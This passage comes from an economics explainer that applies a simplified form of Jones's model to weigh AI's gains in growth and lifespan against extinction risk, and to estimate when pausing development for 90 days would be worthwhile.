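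The answer changes if AI also lengthens life. Suppose that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year. In a simplified version of Jones's calculation, the value of a person's future rises from 6 ÷ 0.02 = 300 to 6 ÷ 0.015 = 400, even if consumption doesn't grow. That person should accept an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent. The value of a year of life, 6, cancels out, so it no longer matters how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Extinction and medicine both change how many years people live, and an extra year is not worth less to a rich person. But this calculation counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about later generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

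Jones's simple model compares using AI with stopping, but Amodei wants to slow down, and the same numbers give a rough estimate of when a delay of, say, 90 days is worthwhile. Losing 90 days of 10 per cent growth would lower consumption by about 2.5 per cent. With *v* at 6, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would also have halved the number of deaths, nearly 8 million more people would die during the delay. That is about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, and it raises the required reduction in risk by another 0.1 points. Waiting 90 days before each of ten new models would require a reduction roughly ten times as large. Nobody yet has good evidence of how much such a wait would lower the risk, which depends largely on what the testers do with the time.
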